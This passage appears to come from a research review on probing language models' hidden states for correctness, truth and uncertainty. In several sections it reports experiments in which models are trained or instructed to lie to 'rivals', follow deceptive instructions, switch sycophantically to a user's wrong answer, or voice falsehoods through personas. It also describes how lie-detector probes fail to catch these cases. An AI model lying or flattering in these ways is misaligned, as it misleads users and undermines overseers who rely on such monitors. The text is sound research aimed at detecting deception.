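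They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. Two of the output scores measured how likely the model was to generate an answer. The third, P(True), was the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The hidden-state score came from a linear probe for correctness. Its $K_q$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% higher for Gemma-2-9B.

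One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". With ties counted as failures, P(True) ranked five of eight answer pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

P(True), the probability a model gives to an answer being true when asked, was the best output score in every setting. A model can therefore be unlikely to generate a correct answer and still give it a high probability of being true. Gekhman and colleagues found that for 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, although the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. But their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and they tested only three, none of which was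 trained on labels.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues designed their logic task to have one-word outputs and exact labels. They used 30 argument structures, each written out for 20 topics, which gave 600 arguments. Each argument had a true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as an added negation or two swapped names. They listed the premises in the prompt and asked the model to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by memorising how a particular structure ends.

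On this task, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, for an accuracy of 50%, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.964. Comparing these two numbers exaggerates how much the probe finds that the logits do not, because the model's logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes from YES to NO.

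The remedy is to answer YES only if the margin exceeds a threshold $\tau$ instead of zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted $\tau$ on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. The fitted $\tau$ was about 2.9 and raised accuracy to 81.0%. Setting $\tau$ to the median margin worked just as well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

This is about as much as a threshold can achieve. Suppose the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

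$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi(d/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.887 gives $d = 1.71$ and a best accuracy of 80%. For the probe's AUROC of 0.964, the formula gives 90%, and its measured accuracy was 89.8%. Of the roughly 40 points between the model's accuracy and the probe's, the threshold accounts for 31, and only the other 9 depend on something that the probe reads and the margin lacks.

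Adding worked examples to the prompt has much the same effect as moving the threshold. Four examples moved the mean margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but barely changed the margin's AUROC, which went from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could.

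Villuri and colleagues also tested five models while varying the wording of the question, the answer words and their order. Across the 90 configurations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the mean margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), but the margin's AUROC varied much less. A change of prompt can therefore greatly reduce a model's accuracy while having much less effect on how well its logits separate valid from invalid conclusions.

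In larger Qwen3 models the threshold was already well placed, and the probe had little left to add.

| Logic task | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

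At 8B, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.019. Free-form accuracy dropped at this size because 113 of the 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who compared the probe only with these replies would find a large gap and might attribute it to hidden knowledge.

### Threshold, readout or missing information

The probe's weights are fitted to the truth labels, while the logit margin uses weights from the model's unembedding. When a model's answers are uninformative, comparing the two scores shows where the model goes wrong. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

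| Case | Probe AUROC | Margin AUROC | What can improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Misaligned readout | High | Near 0.5 | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent information | Low | Low | Neither |

A readout is misaligned when the hidden state separates correct from incorrect answers along one direction but the unembedding reads another. Misalignment was a minor factor in the logic task. The separation between valid and invalid conclusions along the unembedding's direction was 75% as large as along the probe's direction in the 0.6B model, and equally large in the 4B model.

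"Absent" can only mean that a linear probe did not find the truth label at the layers and positions tested. If the hidden state encoded the label only as a product of two features, both scores would be near 0.5 even though the information was there. The scheme also leaves out reversed readouts. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the arbitrary letters A and B, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse, so shifting the threshold cannot correct it.

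A second task tests whether the method correctly shows when information is missing. In it, an ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model must judge whether a statement of the ant's final position is true. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. For paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, which suggests that the model retained little information about the ant's position.

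On the easy maze, with paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, the widest gap between the two in the study. Assuming bell-curve distributions, the best threshold on such a margin would be only about 56% accurate, so the easy maze comes closer to a misaligned readout than the logic task does. The logits therefore contain nearly everything a probe can find on the logic task, but not on every task of this kind.

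Other evidence for a misaligned readout comes from trials that a model gets wrong. A probe trained on other structures correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 logic trials that the 4B model answered incorrectly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate answer. In one setting, the probe recovered the correct candidate 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. But this probe read the final layer, where the correct candidate may have had the second-highest logit. If so, the output distribution also contained the answer.

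### What the text gives away

A probe can also beat the margin by using clues in the wording. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, so that nothing could be deduced, the probe's AUROC on the logic task fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. The probe could apparently detect many false conclusions because they were odd sentences, especially those with an added negation. When the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, removing the premises reduced the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so on these trials the probe depended mostly on the content of the premises.

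The problem is worse when models write their own answers. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and trained probes to predict whether the conclusions were correct. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels based on matching keywords, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe had 0.856. With stricter labels from two AI judges, the baseline reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe reached 0.818.

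The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot without access to the hidden states. The hidden states may still contain more information, but a probe's success on generated text is weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless the probe beats a baseline that doesn't use hidden states.

### Misconceptions and corrupted reasoning

The gap between probes and output-based scores is much larger on questions that invite a popular mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions built around common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers supplied. In the four models for which the paper compared methods, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while scores based on the output, including P(True), had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64.

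On three ordinary question sets, Qwen2-7B showed no such gap. P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple classifier based on the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers reached 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues explain that the model is confident in the wrong answer on misconceptions, so its output probabilities reflect what the model treats as true, not whether the answer is correct.

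AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a misplaced threshold like Qwen3-0.6B's can't explain these results. A bias that varies between questions could explain some of them. If P(True) is high for every answer about one topic and low for every answer about another, AUROC falls because it also compares answers to different questions. Gekhman and colleagues' pairwise measure would remove this effect.

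It is also unclear how much the probe learned about correctness in general. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the ordinary question sets, so they may have learned what distinguishes the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The probe's direction does have some effect on the output. When Cho and colleagues added it to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B during generation, the error rate fell from 61% at the strongest negative setting to 52% at the strongest positive one. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

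Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied multi-step arithmetic problems in which they silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe distinguished these corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for types of error missing from the probe's training data. The models' replies almost never expressed doubt, and the best of six uncertainty measures computed from the output reached an AUROC of only 0.694.

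These six measures, including the entropy of the next-token distribution, reflect the model's uncertainty about what to write next. The logit margin for a direct question about whether the earlier step was wrong might have done better, as it did in the logic task. It is also unclear what the probe detects. At the last token, its AUROC rose from 0.5 to about 0.9 in the first layer alone, which seems early for a check of the arithmetic. Surface features of the replaced numbers, such as their size or unit, may have contributed.

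Goel and colleagues found that the same probe could not predict whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC among corrupted problems was between 0.47 and 0.53. They regard this as their central result, but a perfect corruption detector would produce it too, because it would give every corrupted problem the same score, and a constant score has an AUROC of 0.5 for any label. Testing whether the hidden state predicts failure would require a second probe trained with failure as its target.

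"Correctness" can refer to different labels. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) has a model judge computer programs and trains probes on the same hidden state for two targets, whether the program is correct and whether the model's verdict on it is correct. If "correct" is coded as $+1$ and "incorrect" as $-1$ throughout, the second label is the first multiplied by the verdict. A hidden state can therefore encode the first label linearly without encoding the second linearly. The two labels are identical when a model judges every program correct, as Qwen3-0.6B did.

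Another way to separate a probe from the output is to test it where the output is wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) has the model judge whether its own answer is correct, then selects the items where this judgement disagrees with the truth label. A probe that only copied the judgement would have an AUROC of 0 on these items, even if its overall score was high.

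### Uncertainty as the target

Truth labels are external to the model. One can instead use the model's own uncertainty as the probe target, measured by how much its answers to a question vary. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the resulting groups,

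$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers mean the same, $H$ is 0. If seven are Paris, two Naples and one Rome, it is 0.80 nats. Kossen and colleagues divided the values into high and low at the cut-off that made the two groups most uniform, and trained a linear probe on this label. The probe then needs only one hidden state and no repeated sampling.

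The probe's AUROC for detecting high semantic entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95 in the middle and later layers, and it worked nearly as well before the model had written any of its answer. When Llama-2-7B was given a passage that contained the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output fell too, although its training had included no such passages. One of the best scores, on the biomedical question set BioASQ, is weaker evidence because many of the questions are yes-or-no. These tend to have low entropy, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question.

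Kossen and colleagues also compared the entropy probe with a probe trained on correctness at predicting whether answers were correct. On the datasets used for training, neither probe was consistently better, with average differences from −2.0 to 2.8 points of AUROC across models. On new datasets, the entropy probe was better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They suggest that uncertainty is easier to decode because it is a property of the model, and that correctness probes may pick up clues specific to their training data, such as which subjects the model is good at.

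Semantic entropy misses consistent mistakes because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of 0. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 for correctness, and that probes trained on entropy-based labels could not separate correct from incorrect answers. The better target therefore depends on which errors one expects, since uncertainty works when the model is guessing but confident mistakes require a truth label.

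Training a probe on truth labels may not be enough to detect false answers that come from a misleading association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish these from false answers with no basis in what the model has learned. They report that the internal processes behind the misleading associations resemble those of correct recall, and conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. This is compatible with the probe's high scores on TruthfulQA, where it judged answers that the dataset supplied and had seen labelled examples of the same sort of misconception. Detecting a false association in a model's own answer to an unfamiliar question is harder.

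Several studies report that correctness and confidence lie along different directions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes predicted accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.55 and the model's stated confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.85, and that the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a cosine similarity of −0.01 between a probe for correctness and a probe for whether the model would answer or abstain.

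A cosine near zero is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Even correlated targets can have perpendicular probe directions, as in the six-state example. The abstention study found stronger evidence when it plotted each trial by its position along the two directions. The trials split clearly into answers and abstentions but only weakly into correct and incorrect ones, and all four combinations occurred at roughly the rates expected if the two labels were independent.

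## When a probe is trained on truth labels, does it measure truth?

Correctness probes usually classify answers to questions. Other studies give a language model plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and train a probe to predict whether each one is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that sufficiently large models represent the truth of such statements linearly, along a *truth direction*. This direction was estimated as the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements.

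The direction a probe finds depends on the network's training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals. On held-out statements, all four had an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 to 0.58 with a copy of the model that had random weights.

Jayabahu summarises Levinstein and Herrmann as arguing that probes trained on truth labels fail to generalise and probably don't measure what a model believes. A probe trained on true and false statements could equally learn any other property that matches truth in that set. The main candidates are how likely the text is, whether the names in the sentence belong together, and which answer the prompt calls for.

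### True text and likely text

Language models learn to predict text, and true statements are often more predictable than false ones. After "The city of Paris is in", the word "France" is far likelier than "Japan". A probe trained on truth labels for such sentences could instead learn how likely each sentence is, or just that "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

Negated statements can show whether a probe detects truth or only familiar pairs of names. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but contains a familiar pair, so a probe that detects such pairs scores false negated statements above true ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran this test in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities. By layer 8, the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements,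 however, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it ranked them correctly only in the middle layers.

The early probes, unlike the middle-layer probes, thus behave like detectors of familiar pairs. This doesn't rule out every explanation based on likelihood, because a model that processes negation may also assign higher probability to true negated statements than to false ones. A more direct test would use improbable true statements and probable false ones, with probability calculated from the model's own logits.

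Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a network trained only to predict text might separate true statements from false ones. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones, so knowing whether the text so far is accurate helps to predict the rest. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, true and false statements became linearly separable, which reduced its prediction error further.

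If this is how truth directions arise, they exist because they help the model predict text. They may then represent what generally accurate sources would say, which can differ from what is true. Bao and colleagues concede that truth probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

### Affirmative and negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with a model that has two directions. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write it as

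$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state of the dataset, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative sentences and $-1$ for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive direction. In the city statements, the product $\tau p$ is $+1$ whenever the sentence names the country where the city lies, with or without a "not". The direction $t_P$ therefore encodes whether the city is in the named country.

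Among affirmative statements, where $p$ is always $+1$, the averages of true and false statements differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$. A difference-of-means probe therefore points along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements, the averages differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Along the probe's direction, this gives a separation of

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top\, 2(t_G - t_P) = 2\big(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\big).$$

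On negated statements, the probe works if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, performs at chance if they have the same length, and scores false statements above true ones if $t_P$ is longer. If half of the true training statements and half of the false ones are negated, the $t_P$ terms cancel and the difference of means points along $t_G$ alone.

Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this formula, although it is only approximate for the logistic regression they used. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and $t_G$ about 9%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. To get an AUROC near 0 on a test set in which every sentence is negated, a probe has to follow the product $\tau p$. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing polarity, but polarity alone would give an AUROC of 0.5 on that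 set.

Bürger and colleagues found two directions in models from several families, as well as for German sentences and statements joined by "and" or "or". Poulis and colleagues reply that this analysis used a single layer, layer 12 for Llama, where the model is midway between the two codes. The two-direction account may be correct for that layer but not for the whole network.

Bao and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

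However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, and they read each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, close to where $t_G$ overtakes $t_P$. A smaller model might make the same transition at a later layer, so the comparison between models might partly reflect the choice of layer. Measuring every layer of each model would show whether it ever makes the transition.

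### The answer that the prompt calls for

When a model answers truthfully, its answer matches the statement's truth label, so a truth probe may be detecting the planned answer instead of truth. Long and colleagues separated truth from the model's answer by asking models to judge statements under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 97% of affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict its "True" or "False" answer under all three prompts.

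Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of three prompts and found high accuracy under all of them. They infer that one hyperplane in the middle layers predicts the answer under every prompt, and that the model therefore preserves the facts when it lies. But the probes would be just as accurate if the hidden states encoded the model's answer instead of the truth. If a model always obeys the instruction to lie, its answer is the truth label with the values swapped, and a refitted probe can predict swapped labels equally well by reversing its weights. Telling the two explanations apart requires training a probe under one instruction and testing it unchanged under the opposite one.

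### Two labels that agree during training

Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival makes this test possible. Let $t$ be the secret bit and $a$ the prescribed answer, which is truthful for an ally and false for a rival. On ally trials, $a = t$, so a researcher who trains one probe for $t$ and another for $a$ uses the same hidden states and labels for both and gets the same probe twice. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Testing the probe on more ally trials cannot show whether to call it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

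On rival trials, $a = 1 - t$, so the two names imply opposite predictions. Among all pairs of rival trials with different values of $t$, the AUROC against the truth is the share in which the trial with $t = 1$ has the higher probe output, and the AUROC against the prescribed answer is the share in which the trial with $t = 0$ does. Ties count half towards each, so $\text{AUROC}_t + \text{AUROC}_a = 1$ for any model and any layer. Jayabahu checked this on 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found no deviations beyond rounding errors.

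He trained some models by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and instructed others to lie to rivals. He then compared probes trained on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. He trained all the probes to predict the truth and tested them on the same held-out rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, trained on ally trials | Truth AUROC, trained on both |
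|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

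All scores come from the final layer. The probe that scored 0.006 for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe trained on both contexts recovered the bit perfectly from the same hidden states, so the 0.006 does not show that training had taught the model to hide or discard the truth. Reversing the sign of the ally-trained probe would not give the same result, because the reversed probe would fail on ally trials. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.53 to 0.59.

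The two constant-answer models always told rivals the same value, whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false by chance. Probes trained on these models' ally trials still ranked rival trials mostly by the true bit. Aliasing therefore doesn't determine which label an ally-trained probe will follow on rival trials.

A probe trained on truth labels can also follow different labels at different layers. In Jayabahu's main plots, every model whose ally-trained probe was reversed at the final layer had an earlier layer where the probe ranked rival trials perfectly by the true bit. In one Gemma run, the probe's AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27, and 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer. Jayabahu notes that Mallen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to give wrong answers in some contexts. Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer,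 while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

The probes in the table that were trained on both contexts also had more training examples (700) than those trained only on ally trials (about 350), and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. More ally trials could not have distinguished the two labels, but they might have changed the direction that the probe found. The result shows that the bit was linearly decodable, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

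Two labels can also be partly aliased. Jayabahu describes lie detectors trained to tell whether the prompt instructed the model to lie, which is a different label from whether the model did lie. Suppose half of the prompts ask for honesty and half for lies. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on a share

$$\gamma = \tfrac12\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

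of the examples. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so $\gamma$ was 0.785. For a model that always obeys, it is 1.

Jayabahu tested whether this kind of detector needs lies to work by inserting replies that stated no value for the bit and so could not be false. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test prompts came from games seen in training and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the games and the wording were new. A high score at distinguishing the instructions is therefore not evidence that a probe can recognise a lie.

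### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher comparing several prompts or models can refit the probe for each one or train it once and keep it frozen. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of an instruction to treat rivals differently. He trained the frozen probe on ally trials with one wording and applied it to the other 14.

On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly. Both probes used the same hidden states from the same model, so the difference came from the probes, and the low score does not show that the wording reversed the model's representation of truth.

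With a few hundred examples and 4,096 coordinates, many directions separate the ally trials perfectly. On rival trials, some of these directions track the bit, some track the prescribed answer, and others track a mix of the two. A small change in the training states can probably change which direction the probe learns. The model lied almost equally often under two of the wordings, 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

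A frozen probe can fail even when its target is still linearly decodable. When Jayabahu took a probe trained on both contexts in the original game and applied it unchanged to a game where the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. A probe refitted on the new game reached 1.000. From the frozen probe alone, he might have concluded that the bit was missing. He recommends reporting both, since a refitted probe tests whether the target is linearly decodable in each condition and a frozen probe tests whether one direction works in all of them.

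### When the model has to infer the truth

In the original game, the prompt contains the bit. A probe with perfect accuracy may therefore be detecting a copy of the input, which would reveal little about whether the model tracks what is true. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result.

In the second game, the prompt gives the numbers of items in two queues and a rule, such as that the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. Which queue is larger and the direction of the rule both vary, so neither alone determines the bit. A probe trained on both contexts was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and later reached 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the bit. When trained on only two of the four question templates, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 on.

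None of the models in this second game lied to rivals reliably, so Jayabahu could not repeat the central comparison. He also found no clear sign that the models used the direction that best recovered the bit. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding that direction to the hidden state made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, he shifted the hidden state at layer 32 and measured the rate of truthful answers on trials where the bit was 1. Shifting along the direction trained on the ally context moved the rate between 16% and 93%. The direction trained on both contexts moved it only between 37% and 52%, although it predicted the truth better.

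### Conjunctions, counting and arithmetic

If a probe measures truth, it should work on sentences that combine facts in new ways. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes scored above chance on both kinds of joined statement, but on three of the six topics they did clearly better on those joined by "and".

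The weaker results with "or" may come from the model. When Long and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B to judge such statements under a neutral prompt, it was right on 93% of those with "and" but only 53% of those with "or". If the model can't determine whether a statement is true, its hidden state may not contain a truth value for a probe to find.

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained and tested on lists of two cities was almost perfect. With five cities, the AUROC fell to about 0.75, and most of the drop occurred between two and three cities. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on lists of five.

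Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes became accurate on single operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, only in later layers, and probes trained on statements with two operations scored about 0.65 on statements with three. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a statement can be checked by recalling facts. They leave the comparison with the model's own performance to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether the truth direction fails on hard statements or the model fails to evaluate them.

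The prompt also affects which direction a probe learns. When Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe directions had a low cosine similarity with those for bare statements, though different wordings of the question gave similar directions. With the question, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, which they had not done without it. This may be because the question gives the model the same task for every statement, which is to prepare an answer. But the truth label would then coincide with the planned answer, so better transfer isn't necessarily evidence of a better truth probe.

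### Truth in context

Bao and colleagues also applied their statement probes to questions and answers. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, these probes had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. Using three wrong examples among the five in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seemed to track whether the final answer was correct rather than how accurate the text was in general. On the trivia set TriviaQA, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct.

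In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how supporting or conflicting text changes the truth direction. For each statement, they had a model write one completion that supported it and one that refuted it, and used the dataset's label to decide which completion was true. Their "truth vector" is the hidden state just before the true completion minus the one just before the false completion. They computed this vector with and without context and measured the angle between the two versions. The angle was near 90 degrees in early layers, fell to a minimum around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then levelled off or rose again. Context that contradicted the model's knowledge produced larger angles than context that agreed with it.

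The truth labels do not affect this measurement. A statement's vector is "support" minus "refute" if the statement is true, and the reverse if it is false. Changing the label therefore reverses the vectors with and without context, which leaves the angle between them unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues would have found the same angles if they had labelled the completions "support" and "refute". Their results describe how context changes the model's representation of the side it has to argue for, which may or may not involve truth. The same applies to their finding that context usually makes the vector longer, since reversing a vector does not change its length.

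### New kinds of truth and lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well truth probes transfer across five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but failed almost entirely on two datasets about lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

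The first dataset covers sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a profile in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. In the second, *expectation-inverted* dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements. In this dataset, they labelled true statements as lies.

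In the second dataset, a probe that followed the facts perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, and one that followed the user's expectation would have 1. A score of about 0.55 therefore fits neither reading. A probe trained on the inverted labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, as expected if it partly followed the facts with the sign reversed.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model has general truth directions, which probes trained on a single dataset fail to find. They propose that the model also has directions specific to one or a few domains.

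However, a probe can succeed on several domains even if they share no representation of truth. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state is $\pm 1$ for true and false statements about geography and 0 for all ethical statements, while the second coordinate does the same for ethics and is 0 for geography. A probe trained on geography has weights $(1, 0)$ and performs at chance on ethics. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ separates true from false in both domains, although each domain uses a different coordinate. The joint target in the experiment also differs from factual truth, because the opposite answer counts as correct on the inverted dataset.

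Interventions gave some support to this more modest reading. Shifting hidden states along directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along a general direction slightly reduced its performance.

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe transfers from the similarity between two probe directions, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Their measure weights the directions by the covariance of the test states:

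$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If probe $B$ is nearly perfect on its own domain, another probe whose outputs correlate with those of $B$ must do well there too, so the high $R^2$ does not independently explain transfer. The ordinary cosine predicts transfer less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, because it gives equal weight to directions along which the states hardly vary.

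The failure on sycophancy came partly from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.59 at 8 billion and 0.62 at 70 billion.

Personas cause similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. If only the incorrect answers come from a persona, a probe can succeed by detecting the persona. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth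 is uncorrelated with properties like persona.

### The world's labels or the model's

A truth label normally records whether a statement is true in the world. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that this label may differ from what the model has learned. We can confirm the statement "The city of Bissau is not in Congo" on a map, but a model may have learned the opposite or never encountered Bissau. If a probe misclassifies the statement, it may have misread the model, or it may have correctly detected that the model learned something false.

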